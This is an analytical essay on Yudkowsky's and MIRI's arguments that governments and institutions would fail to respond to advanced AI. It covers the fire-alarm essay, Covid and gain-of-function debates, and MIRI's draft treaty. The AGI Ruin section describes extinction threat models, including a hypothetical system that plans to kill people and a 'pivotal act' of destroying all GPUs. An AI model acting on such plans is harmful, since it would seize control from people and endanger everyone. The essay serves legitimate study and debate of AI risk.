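# Yudkowsky and MIRI on why institutions would fail to respond to advanced AI, fast or slow

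## The 2017 argument that no warning sign will be agreed on

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and researcher who has worked since about 2000 on the dangers of AI that outperforms people. He co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. For most of its history, MIRI did technical research on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. *The Problem*, MIRI's statement of its position, describes human extinction as the default outcome if governments do not halt development.

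Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people can do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from about human level to far above it. Some researchers expect takeoff to last days or months, while others expect years of continuous progress.

If takeoff lasted several years, governments and companies would see increasingly capable systems, and probably some accidents, before anything irreversible happened, and they could respond. Yudkowsky doubts this will happen. He thinks takeoff will probably be fast, and that institutions would fail even if it were slow. A person can accept either claim and reject the other. His essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", which MIRI published in October 2017, mainly concerns the second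 claim.

Yudkowsky responds to a position common at the time, which held that AGI was decades off, that nobody could do useful alignment work yet, and that the work could start once AGI came nearer. He borrows a reply from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who said that if astronomers spotted an alien ship due in thirty years, people would start thinking about it today. Yudkowsky adds that those who wait are waiting for an event that will make it clear to everyone that it is time to start, and he argues that no such event will come.

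### Smoke and alarms

The argument starts from a psychology experiment in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Latane and Darley, 1968), in which students filled out a questionnaire as smoke began to fill the room. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke. Of those who sat with two actors told to ignore it, 10% did. In eight groups of three real participants, someone reported the smoke in only three groups (38%). If each participant had an independent 75% chance of reporting it, at least one would do so in over 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³).

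Yudkowsky attributes this to pluralistic ignorance. Nobody in the room is sure what the smoke means, and nobody wants to look panicky, so each person tries to look calm while glancing at the others. Everyone sees that the others look calm and takes that as a sign that nothing is wrong.

The essay centers on Yudkowsky's explanation of why a fire alarm gets people to leave a building when smoke might not. An alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, and he could not recall ever leaving a building because of an alarm when there was a fire, yet people still leave. He argues that the alarm creates common knowledge. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody loses face by walking out. If people's unease in front of smoke came from doubt about whether there was a fire, an alarm should make them feel more uncertain, because it is weaker evidence.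 He infers that the unease comes mostly from fear that others see the situation differently.

The experimental finding has held up, with qualifications. Barleben and O'Mahony's *Bystander Effect* describes a 1981 review in which people on their own helped more often than people in groups in 48 of 56 comparisons. About 75% of lone individuals helped, against less than 53% in groups. *The Bystander-Effect*, by Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), pooled 105 effects from more than 7,700 participants and found an average of g = −0.35, which means the presence of others lowered helping by about a third of a standard deviation. That is a modest effect, far smaller than the drop from 75% to 10% in the smoke room.

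The bystander effect is also weaker in dangerous situations and when the bystanders are ordinary people instead of actors told to stay passive. The 10% figure therefore comes from a set-up that favors the effect. In one of Fischer's experiments, reported in *The Psychologist*, participants saw a man become violent toward a woman. When the man was small and skinny, 50% of those sitting alone went to help, but only 6% of those with others did. When he was large, 44% of those alone and 40% of those with others helped.

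Footage from real streets supports this. *A golden age of behavioural social psychology* reviews an analysis of security-camera recordings from Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa, in which at least one bystander intervened in just over 90% of incidents of public aggression. This figure is comparable to the 38% for smoke-room groups, not to the figures for individuals. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* describes a reverse effect, in which the presence of others makes intervention in a dangerous emergency more likely. But danger does not always remove the inhibition. *Bystanders’ willingness to assist using automated external defibrillators during cardiac arrest* found that people were less willing to run for help or fetch the device when others were there, and less willing to help when they thought someone more competent was present.

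Fischer's group explains the pattern by suggesting that people recognize a dangerous emergency as real faster and more clearly than a less dangerous one. If so, ambiguity accounts for much of the inhibition in the smoke room. This supports Yudkowsky's argument, because he claims that signs of AGI will stay ambiguous. It also opens his argument to an objection, because if the signs gradually became clearer, the inhibition should gradually fade too, and nobody would need an alarm. Either way, none of these studies tested the analogy between strangers in a room for a few minutes and governments and research fields over many years.

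### Do alarms work that way?

In her long reply "Beyond fire alarms", Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, argues that fires themselves do not have a fire alarm in Yudkowsky's sense. She is agnostic about whether AGI will have one. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a participant sitting among actors stays put even though an alarm rings as well. In another film, people who hear an alarm wait to be told what to do, then leave readily once a person in a vest tells them to.

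Grace suggests that fire alarms get people out in several ways. They wake sleepers and make an unbearable noise. In a school or dormitory, they show that an authority has decided everyone must leave. They also give cautious people something to point to besides their own judgment. Grace sees a direct parallel with AI, where it is easier to ask whether someone has seen what GPT-3 (a language model from 2020) can do than to announce that AI seems frightening. Most of these effects come in degrees and can help a few people before they help everyone.

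Grace expects delay rather than the paralysis Yudkowsky describes. People act on a risk less when others are watching, so concern grows more slowly than it should, but it still grows. For example, one person remarks on a smell, another agrees, and a third goes to look. When a few people stake their reputations early, it becomes easier for the next few to join them. She names ozone depletion and recombinant DNA among the risks that people took seriously without any single moment of general agreement. Yudkowsky tells readers to act now because permission will never arrive, while Grace tells them to keep reading the evidence and to correct for a bias toward nonchalance.

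Grace is not sure that shame about fear explains the experiment. The participants who stayed in the room said afterwards that they had decided the smoke was not from a fire. Many thought it was steam or air-conditioning vapor, and two thought it was a truth gas. In an earlier study by the same psychologists, people responded less to an emergency even when the other participants could not see what they did. Grace also lists acts that feel hard in front of an audience but involve no fear, such as wearing a cape in public. A general reluctance to stand out would explain all of these. Her own evidence is an uneven mix of videos, tweets and introspection, and it does more to weaken Yudkowsky's explanation than to establish another. One reader of her reply accepted that alarms are rare but drew the opposite conclusion, that societies cope badly without them, as the response to COVID-19 suggested.

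A comment under Yudkowsky's essay raises a point that may be more damaging. The commenter observes that smoke is also public, yet people react differently to alarms, in large part because schools have drilled them to do so since childhood. Institutions created the common knowledge attached to the bell in advance, through practice. Grace similarly describes fire alarms as social infrastructure, and she adds that a rule written long before the emergency, by people with no reason to be afraid, avoids the embarrassment altogether.

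On this view, someone could build an alarm for AI by choosing a fairly arbitrary result beforehand and training people to act when it occurs. Yudkowsky argues that no development in AI will produce agreement by itself, but a drill does not need one that does. It does need an authority willing to set it up. The commenter also conceded that the effort might be beside the point, since people ought to be evacuating already.

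### Why the evidence would stay arguable

Yudkowsky claims that every warning sign short of a running AGI will be open to dispute, not that there will be no signs. He gives several reasons.

Yudkowsky begins with inventors' own predictions. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky's reading is that people often say "fifty years" because they don't see how to do something, and that this feels the same two years before the event as it does fifty years before. Outsiders are in a worse position, because the date depends on what the best-informed few know, while most people in a field estimate it from their own average knowledge. Physicists outside Fermi's project could reasonably have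 thought a chain reaction was decades away while his pile was already running at the University of Chicago.

Tools also improve. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how far back one would have to go for a single computer-science graduate with modern tools to be able to do in a week anything the whole research community could do with neural networks at that time. The most common answer was five years. But researchers at the frontier always work on whatever is hard with current tools, so their work will feel no easier as AGI approaches.

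Milestones are also ambiguous because when a program does something that people thought required general intelligence, observers can conclude either that AI has advanced or that the task was easier than it looked. After the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, the second conclusion was mostly right. Yudkowsky thought that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go, showed some real progress toward generality, but he granted that anyone could publicly argue otherwise. He added that leading scientists had already said they would be convinced when they could see how to build AGI with current tools, no longer found their work difficult, or were impressed by a machine's intelligence in conversation. He thought AGI would more or less have arrived by the time any of those things happened.

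At a conference where eminent researchers had agreed that AGI was very far off, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive achievement that they were very confident nobody could manage within two years. After a silence, two panelists answered. One named a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other named a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Programs then scored 50 to 60%. Within months a paper reported up to 70%, which did not disprove the prediction but quickly narrowed the margin. Yudkowsky took the silence to mean that the researchers' confident talk of decades was not based on any model. His reading is shrewd, but it rests on one anecdote, and the silence might also have meant ordinary caution before a sharp questioner.

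Better evidence comes from a survey Grace had led of 352 researchers who had presented at two major machine-learning conferences in 2015. Asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, they gave a 50% chance at 121 years. A random subset was instead asked when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their figure was 44 years. Yudkowsky attributed the gap to a social sense of what one is supposed to say. Commenters pointed instead to the order of the questions. Respondents asked about occupations had first given dates for four particular jobs, then for a job they expected machines to take over especially late. To be consistent, they had to give an even later date for "all occupations". The commenter who proposed this still thought that respondents had not reflected for even five minutes. The gap remains good evidence that expert timelines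 in 2016 were unstable, but it does little to show that the experts were trying to look respectable.

The cases of Wright and Fermi need more care, because Yudkowsky chose them for being wrong and did not count forecasts that came out right. Another comment uses a 20-sided die to show why such forecasts may not even have been errors. Suppose someone rolls the die until a 1 appears, and let E be the expected number of rolls. The first roll always happens, and there is a 19/20 chance that the player must then start again, so E = 1 + (19/20)E, which gives E = 20. The expected wait is still 20 after a hundred failures, so a perfectly rational forecaster will keep saying "twenty more" right up to the roll that produces the 1. Everyone can know this in advance, but no one can use it to make a better forecast.

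If each year brought a fixed 5% chance of AGI, "about twenty years" would be the correct estimate every year, including the last year before AGI arrived. There would be no warning, even if everyone reasoned well. Waiting for the estimate to fall would still be a mistake, since the chance of AGI within the next five years would already be about 23%.

Yudkowsky has to assume that after each AI breakthrough, nobody will know how many more remain. If the player in the example instead needed five 1s and could count them, the expected wait would start at 100 rolls and fall by 20 with each 1. The wait for the last 1 would be as unpredictable as before, but the player would have had plenty of notice that the end was getting closer. Yudkowsky holds that AI resembles the original game. Grace's accumulating evidence resembles the modified one, and the historical anecdotes don't establish which comparison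 is right.

### The law of continued failure

Yudkowsky's last argument is that even if a fairly good sign appeared, the response would be poor. He cites what he calls the law of continued failure, which holds that an institution that is failing massively and obviously will generally not start acting intelligently at the next shock. His example is a country that uses a nine-digit number, stored as plain text, as the password for everyone's bank accounts and credit applications (the description fits the American Social Security number). He says it will not correct course after a disaster exposes a hundred million of those numbers, because a country competent enough to react well would have avoided the arrangement. Likewise, authorities that are unconcerned about aliens due in thirty years will, by default, mishandle an uncertain sign that the aliens may be five years away.

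This step moves the argument from evidence to institutions, and it does not depend on the speed of takeoff, because extra years don't help an institution that lacks the competence to use them. The earlier claim about signs is less clearly independent of speed. Some readers think it relies on a very fast takeoff, since the public could hardly stay unaware of AI that had been transforming ordinary life for years. Yudkowsky did put substantial probability on people outside a secret project seeing little until the end. But he also described a gradual version, in which impressive papers appear faster and faster and it becomes respectable to say that AGI is fifteen years away. Even then, he expected prominent researchers to keep protesting that they did not know how to build it.

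Yudkowsky offers little support for the law. He mentions experiments in which paying people reduced their overconfidence and political bias but didn't eliminate them, and notes that those incentives were clear and immediate, unlike "a lot being at stake". He also recalls that people who planned to donate to MIRI "next year" were quite often still planning to donate "next year" a year later. Both observations are about individuals. For institutions, he offers the password example and the premise that repairing a failure takes the same ability that would have prevented it. That premise is doubtful when the obstacle was a lack of attention or political support, since a disaster can bring both, and governments have sometimes tightened rules after one.

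Yudkowsky allows for such cases when he says a system already doing most things right, and failing at only one or two steps, may improve when prodded. The exception is sensible, but it makes the law hard to test. Any institution that reforms after a shock can be classed as having been mostly competent, unless someone recorded beforehand which institutions were failing massively.

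## The argument that governments would fail even with time and warnings

In the autumn of 2021, Yudkowsky debated his views with other researchers, including Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra, Carl Shulman and Rohin Shah, in a series of long chatroom discussions. MIRI published the logs almost unedited as the Late 2021 MIRI Conversations. Most of the talk concerned how hard alignment is and how fast takeoff will be, but part of the 14 September log deals with governments. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, asked Yudkowsky to discuss them so that readers would know what he expected governments to do. Yudkowsky protested that nobody could know that in any detail. He could only say that he distrusted other people's hopeful scenarios, which seemed to come from a nicer world that had handled Covid-19 quite differently.

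### What Yudkowsky expects governments to do

The best case Yudkowsky could find was cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union to avoid nuclear war. The two governments installed a direct line between their leaders. They kept provoking each other, but both avoided steps that might lead to a full nuclear exchange. Yudkowsky treats this as the upper bound on cooperation because it happened within the last hundred years, and he doubts that today's governments could repeat it.

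The example fits poorly with his wider argument. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the hotline in 1963, months after the Cuban missile crisis had brought them close to war, so the best cooperation he could name followed a warning shot. In debates about AI, that term means a harmful or nearly harmful incident that shows the danger while there is still time to respond.

Yudkowsky thought the most likely outcome was that governments would not react at all. He expected them to prepare for AGI about as well as they had prepared for the 2007 mortgage crisis before any mortgages had defaulted. He was not sure this outcome had more than a 50% chance, but he thought it far more likely than any alternative described equally loosely. He did put the chance above 50% that a particular government, such as the American or British one, would prepare no better than governments had for pandemics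 before 2020. He added that cabinet officials from two countries might have a high-level discussion.

If governments do react, Yudkowsky expects them to do exactly the wrong thing in a way nobody could have guessed. In early 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stopped hospitals from using their own Covid tests, while the official tests were giving bad results and the shortage of testing was doing far more harm. He asked what reasoning could have predicted that. The best rule he had found was to expect startling incompetence without trying to predict its form. Almost any blunder would fit this rule, though a competent response would be evidence against it.

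Ngo drew a different lesson from the pandemic, that governments will restrict new technologies at colossal expense when they see even a small risk of large harm. Yudkowsky called this absurdly optimistic. He thought Ngo had taken a massive failure and searched for an abstract description that made it sound like a promise of success next time. Ngo answered that this was not his main prediction. He wanted to show that Yudkowsky was choosing a pessimistic interpretation of events that could be read in other ways.

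Yudkowsky replied that Ngo's description did not fit the FDA's decision well. If it were right, he said, there should have been a worldwide ban on gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that alter a pathogen in ways that can make it more dangerous, but no such ban had followed. Ngo asked what could have led anyone to forecast that many countries would impose unprecedentedly severe lockdowns. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not foreseen the lockdowns or even realized they were an option. He had expected the virus to spread unchecked.

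In a later comment, Ngo argued that serious opposition to AI might well appear. He pointed to nuclear power, vaccines, genetic engineering and geoengineering as technologies that strong political forces had held back, and thought Covid gave some evidence for his view too. He did not conclude that governments would ban everything dangerous. If the opponents of new technology were even roughly rational, he wrote, gain-of-function research would have been among their first targets. The US government did pause funding for some of that research in 2014, but lifted the pause in 2017.

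Ngo has the stronger argument on lockdowns. A forecaster who expected only inaction or petty obstruction would have missed the largest government intervention of the period. But Yudkowsky's complaint was mainly about poor targeting, and lockdowns also show that a government's willingness to impose restrictions is weak evidence that they will be well targeted.

### The decade Ngo expected

Ngo also thought politics might look very different by the time AI became dangerous. He asked whether the hotline would still be the upper bound if the world had gone through a century of change in ten years and people were ten times richer. Soares, who was moderating, said that Ngo expected the important decisions to come after such a decade and a couple of warning shots, while Yudkowsky expected them almost immediately, with chatbots capable of realistic conversation as the only warning.

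Yudkowsky gave two reasons for expecting no such decade. The first was that he thought AI would pass quickly through the range in which it is powerful enough to transform the economy but not powerful enough to end the world. He illustrated this with the task of making two strawberries that are identical down to the cellular level and putting them on a plate. An AI that could do this would have to invent a field of engineering without being able to run many detailed simulations. He expected the first system able to do it to be of a kind that could destroy the world, so any safer design would arrive too late.

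The other reason is regulation. Yudkowsky argued that bureaucracy holds back the modern economy more than a lack of technology does. He said builders already know how to manufacture cheap houses, but the established construction industry lobbied successfully for rules against them. He also said scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, and the rest of the time goes to getting it approved. An AI that did these things better would meet the same obstacles. He could imagine AI lowering GDP by 5% by automatically filing lawsuits and environmental objections. When Ngo asked what impressive products might appear first, Yudkowsky suggested online anime companions, because nobody needs a regulator's approval to release one. A superintelligence that built its own nanotechnology would not need approval either, so on this view the economy might barely change until the end.

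Yudkowsky was less confident in all this than his tone suggests. He said that no principle ruled out a long period of useful, limited AI, and that he would have no right to feel cheated if one arrived. Two months later he added that he would be "very pleasantly surprised" by five years in which AI systems could dramatically raise world output and people actually used them to do it. Ngo agreed that regulation was a huge problem but did not think it was severe enough to produce a fast takeoff. He admitted he had no strong argument for this.

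To explain why AI will not enrich the world, Yudkowsky relies on governments blocking new technology very effectively, which is close to what Ngo had said about them. This is in tension with his argument that governments would fail to respond to AI, though neither of them discussed it. The two positions can be reconciled, because existing rules cover houses and medicines but not the training of an AI system. A government could then hold up most of AI's benefits while leaving the dangerous research alone. It would have failed by regulating the wrong things, and whether it could use the same powers to restrict the research would remain an open question.

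The claim about the missing decade concerns speed and leaves open whether governments would use such a decade well. The mortgage crisis and the pandemic are relevant to that question because governments had years to prepare for both. When Ngo asked about a richer world, Yudkowsky denied that such a world would come, so what he thinks governments would do in it remains unclear from the log.

### Covid as a rehearsal for a slow takeoff

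Victoria Krakovna, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, had already addressed slow takeoff in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020). She uses Christiano's definition, in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. People usually consider a slow takeoff safer because institutions could learn from weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree in time that there is a problem. Krakovna argues that institutions had all these advantages in the pandemic and that most failed to use them.

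Governments had learned some lessons from SARS, but these did not carry over well to COVID-19, which people could spread without symptoms. Western countries had at least a month's notice while the disease spread in China, but most did not stock up on protective equipment or build up testing. Experts had warned of such an outbreak for years, yet in March 2020 people were still dismissing the virus as "just like the flu", and those who wanted early action looked panicky. Krakovna expects the same with AI, where people can dismiss each advance as not real AI. She is not sure that a slow takeoff would be much safer than a fast one unless institutions improve first.

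Readers disputed the comparison. One thought the pandemic looked more like a fast takeoff, since the virus appeared suddenly, while AI doing a large share of the world's work would be as obvious as cars in the street. Krakovna partly agreed. She suggested that the response during 2020 is evidence about a takeoff lasting months, and that the poor preparation before 2020 is evidence about one lasting years. She also doubted that visible AI would bring agreement. If every home had a robot, some people would worry more, and others would say that their own robot showed no sign of taking over the world.

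Shah replied that most institutions had acted within about two months, from mid-January to mid-March 2020. That was too slow for a virus but would be quick in a takeoff lasting years. He also expected the underlying causes of misalignment to show up in weaker systems, where researchers could study them before anyone deployed a dangerous one. This is a fair answer to the charge of slowness, but a weaker one to Krakovna's point that governments neglected cheap precautions in the years before 2020, when they had plenty of time.

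When Krakovna later reviewed her post, she found more failures, such as Britain's delay in locking down against the Alpha variant for fear of canceling Christmas. But she thought governments had reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus. This gave her some hope that institutions improve with practice, at least when new warnings resemble earlier ones, and that accidents with limited AI systems might give institutions that practice.

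### Soares's argument from gain-of-function research

Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, made the case most pointedly in 2022. Early in 2021 he had advised people worried about AI to do everything they could to improve policy on biological risks, as a practice run. He based his argument on the result, and it goes roughly as follows.

1. Covid was a warning shot that cost tens of millions of lives and trillions of dollars.
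2. Stopping gain-of-function research is far easier than restraining AI. Public money often pays for it and only a few researchers care about continuing it, whereas enormous commercial interests favor AI and the case for expecting catastrophe is more abstract.
3. Despite a valiant effort, advocates achieved almost nothing. No global ban or comparable agreement followed, and the US government went on funding the research.
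4. Therefore governments will not coordinate on AI either, even after a warning shot.

Soares considered the reply that sensible advisers were still too junior in 2021 and would carry more weight in twenty years. He had some sympathy for it, but thought that anyone relying on it had to explain why those advisers would be so much more effective in 2041. He also linked the argument to the law of continued failure.

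The first premise needs more support than Soares gave it. Covid was a warning about pandemics, but it was a warning about laboratory research only if the virus may have come from a laboratory, and scientists still disagree about that. A government that believed the virus came from animals did not ignore a warning by leaving the research alone. People could disagree in the same way about what caused an AI accident. That would support Soares's conclusion, but governments would be failing more because the evidence was ambiguous than because they were incompetent.

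People with policy experience criticized the third premise. An adviser based in Britain, who had concluded from the pandemic that influencing policy was easy, effective and neglected, asked what the valiant effort had consisted of, since nobody had listed any campaigns or even policy papers. Another commenter noted that American activists normally expect to spend six to ten years on a major reform. The campaign to let Medicare negotiate drug prices, for example, took eight years and $100 million. By that standard, one can't conclude much from two years without a ban.

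Soares's colleagues also doubted that warning shots would help even where governments responded. One MIRI staff member wrote that an accident might make people more afraid without helping them understand the problem better. The strictest rules might then fall on the most careful developers, or governments might conclude that AI is powerful and that they need more of it. Assuming a disaster in 2023 and AGI in 2050, the staff member guessed that there was an 85% chance of no major effect, a 12% chance that things would get a lot worse and a 3% chance that they would get a lot better, but said this estimate was unstable.

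### Cases where governments did act

One critic listed threats that had produced sensible, or at least strong, government action. Before 2000, governments and companies repaired software that stored years as two digits (the Y2K bug). After the 11 September 2001 attacks, the United States reorganized much of its security apparatus. Under the Nunn-Lugar program, which began in 1991, it paid to secure and dismantle weapons in the former Soviet Union. Governments also track asteroids. *Security, Policy and Legal Challenges of Planetary Defense* (Johnson, 2025) describes international arrangements for this, including a shared warning network. The critic suggested that governments act when a threat is sudden, affects decision-makers personally, fits a good political story and has a ready response.

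Some of these cases are stronger evidence than others. The Y2K bug had a fixed date and a known repair, and nobody profits from asteroids. The reaction to the 2001 attacks was strong but not necessarily well judged. Nunn-Lugar is the strongest evidence, because it put American money and staff into the weapons sites of a recent enemy. That is deeper cooperation than a telephone line, so it casts doubt on Yudkowsky's upper bound, although it came only after the rivalry had ended.

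Another commenter observed that governments are large and varied enough to succeed at a hard task while failing at an easier one. If so, Soares cannot infer failure on AI from failure on gain-of-function research just because AI is harder. The commenter still gave governments only about a 10% chance of behaving sanely on AI.

Countries also handled the first months of Covid very differently. Another critic named Taiwan, Vietnam, New Zealand, Iceland, Australia and Czechia as countries that mostly acted sensibly early on, and estimated that a good response was between one and two standard deviations above the median. If the quality of responses followed a bell curve, between about 2% and 16% of governments would reach that level. Bad responses were therefore common but not inevitable. The critic attributed the good responses to previous experience with SARS, the ability to carry out many measures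 quickly, and having someone who understood the problem well in the room when politicians became frightened. Most other governments copied their neighbors.

The variation in governments' responses is good evidence against the idea that governments are incompetent by nature, but it is less reassuring about AI. New Zealand could close its borders and protect its own people whatever other countries did, but no country can shut out a superintelligence built elsewhere. The outcome depends on how the few governments with leading AI developers behave. One of these is the United States, whose early response the same critic ranked among the highly incompetent ones.

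Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, replied to the list of successes. He denied that Soares expected governments to be perfectly rational and then despaired when they were not. In Soares's view, AGI is harder than anything governments have handled, including nuclear weapons, Y2K and asteroids. Placing much hope in them would require signs that outside advocates can get at least one government to do better than any has before. After Covid, advocates could not even get a response as good as the one to Y2K. Bensinger thought there might never be another test as similar to AI, so people should act on the result of this one. He favored plans that did not depend on governments, though he did not think people should give up on governments entirely.

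Bensinger's reply answers the counterexamples, but it makes the prediction depend largely on how hard it is to survive superintelligence, a technical question that the record of past governments cannot settle. Someone who thinks alignment is only moderately difficult could accept everything he says about Covid and still expect ordinary government performance to be enough.

### What happened to gain-of-function research

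One reader asked Soares in 2022 whether he would change his mind if governments restricted gain-of-function research within a year. Governments did not, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, then prohibited federal funding for it. The National Institutes of Health's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes this as the first explicit prohibition.

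The ban covers experiments that could have serious consequences for society and that aim at, or carry a substantial risk of, any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it evade immunity or recreating an extinct one. An independent board must review borderline proposals, and researchers who fail to report prohibited work can lose federal funding for up to five years. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gave mid-November as the planned start, while the policy allows agencies 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to issue their own guidance.

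Soares's third premise therefore holds only in its global form, because the policy encourages other countries to stop such research but does not bind them. The policy is mixed evidence of government competence. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, told reporters that the rules could be too loose or too strict, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute. About half of the 40 projects that agencies paused in 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. CIDRAP reported the American Society for Microbiology's objection that the ban would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. Yudkowsky could cite the policy's poor targeting, while Ngo could cite the government's willingness to restrict a technology despite real harm to its own scientists.

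The delay may matter more for AI than the quality of the rules. The order came more than five years after the pandemic began, and the policy more than six. A response that slow to an early AI accident might still arrive in time if takeoff lasted a decade, but it would not if takeoff lasted two years. How much governments' slowness matters therefore does depend on the speed of takeoff.

The method used to stop this research would not transfer easily to AI either. The U.S. government stopped the research by refusing to fund it, and a footnote in its policy says that stopping all such work by American organizations will require new legislation. Private companies fund most frontier AI development, so a government that wanted to stop it would need a law from the start.

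## From expecting governments to fail to asking them for a halt

Yudkowsky argues that a law in one country would not be enough, because developers elsewhere would carry on. He explained why in June 2022 in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 points on why he expected AGI to kill everyone. Most concern the technical difficulty of alignment, but a few concern coordination, and in one of these he already gives the condition that a halt would have to meet.

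### Why restraint only buys time

People can learn a lot from AI systems that are too weak to kill everyone, because people survive the mistakes they make with them. Sooner or later someone will run a system that is strong enough to kill everyone, and nobody will be able to correct a mistake with that one. Yudkowsky calls this the first critical try and thinks most of the danger comes from it. He expects that researchers would solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

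Researchers also face a deadline. GPUs, the chips used to train AI, are everywhere, and algorithms keep improving, so weaker and weaker groups become able to build AGI. Yudkowsky guessed that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. If every powerful developer held back, that would only delay the deadline. Removing it would require a complete stop to progress in both hardware and software, everywhere on Earth. In 2022 he gave this as a reason why people can't just decide not to build AGI, but it also describes what a halt would have to achieve. Even without the deadline, researchers would still have to succeed on the first critical try, and he thought that alone would be a terrible threat by historical standards.

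The deadline also makes warning signs less useful. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, DeepMind learns that a moderately strong system is planning to kill people and refuses to run it. Two years later, Facebook's AI lab, whose leaders he accused of openly disdaining talk of AGI safety, destroys the world. A developer that builds only weak, safe systems doesn't prevent this either, since someone else will build a stronger one.

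Yudkowsky concluded that somebody would have to use a powerful AI to perform a pivotal act, a single large action that stops anyone else from building a catastrophic AI. His example was burning all the GPUs in the world. He did not recommend this, but used it as a slight overestimate of how powerful the AI would need to be. Any AI powerful enough to perform a pivotal act could also kill everyone, so its makers would have to align it first.

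Part of this argument is political. Yudkowsky says people can't stop the other developers without such an AI, because those developers don't want to be stopped and are about equally capable. Nobody would need the AI if the major governments agreed to stop them, but he did not pursue that possibility in 2022. Near the end of the list he wrote that a world on course to survive would have had a written, public plan decades earlier, and that our world had none.

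### MIRI changes course

In March 2023 an open letter called on AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky (2023), in the TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, said this would be better than nothing. He had not signed, because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, and he wanted nuclear-armed countries to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that was necessary to enforce the ban. He did not predict that governments would agree, and wrote that if they did, he and his partner would tell each other that a miracle had happened.

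MIRI followed him over the next year. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reported that public communication and policy had become its top priority, ahead of technical research. MIRI said it made the change because it had grown more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time and more hopeful, "relatively speaking", that governments might agree to stop frontier development for a very long time.

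MIRI's leaders were already pessimistic by the end of 2020, having judged that their main research program of the previous three years had largely failed. Before 2023, MIRI saw the obstacles to a treaty as so obvious that it put more hope in using an aligned AI to stop other projects. It became more hopeful about a treaty in 2023, when ChatGPT had made AI a public topic and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Policymakers and the public took the argument more seriously than MIRI had expected. In December 2024 MIRI (2024) wrote that an extinction-level catastrophe was "extremely likely" unless governments jointly suspended frontier research.

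Yudkowsky and Soares took the case to a general audience in September 2025 with their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone will die, and they ask governments for an international ban. The book's website includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, written by people who admit that they are not policymakers and are not well versed in international law. MIRI's governance researchers published a full version in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out fifteen articles with commentary and historical precedents. It is the closest thing MIRI has to the written plan that Yudkowsky had found missing.

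### What the draft agreement would ban

The United States and China would lead the coalition and at first be the only members of its executive council, which acts only by consensus. A technical body would do the daily work, and either country could veto its decisions. Each party would promise not to build superintelligence and to prevent anyone in its territory from doing so. Nobody knows how much more progress it would take to build superintelligence, so the parties would also ban work that brings it substantially closer.

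The main limit is on the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need advance approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and could use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would be free of oversight. Developers could keep using existing models but could add no more than 10²³ FLOP of training to them.

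The upper limit is deliberately below the amount of computation developers had already used to train models. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its model V3, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what an AI can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

A second limit would require any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared, monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip for AI, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect few individuals. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and bring them under monitoring. The book had suggested a limit of eight leading chips, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may have to be lowered to eight.

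Sixteen H100s running at half of their top speed in a low-precision format perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. At that rate, they would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an undeclared cluster just under the size limit could therefore carry out a training run without the required approval, but a banned run would be impractically slow.

That protection would erode if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years, since 3⁴·² is about 100. The undeclared cluster could then train it in a week. The draft therefore also restricts research, including work on more efficient training methods, training spread across many sites, and better AI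 chips. Work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars could continue.

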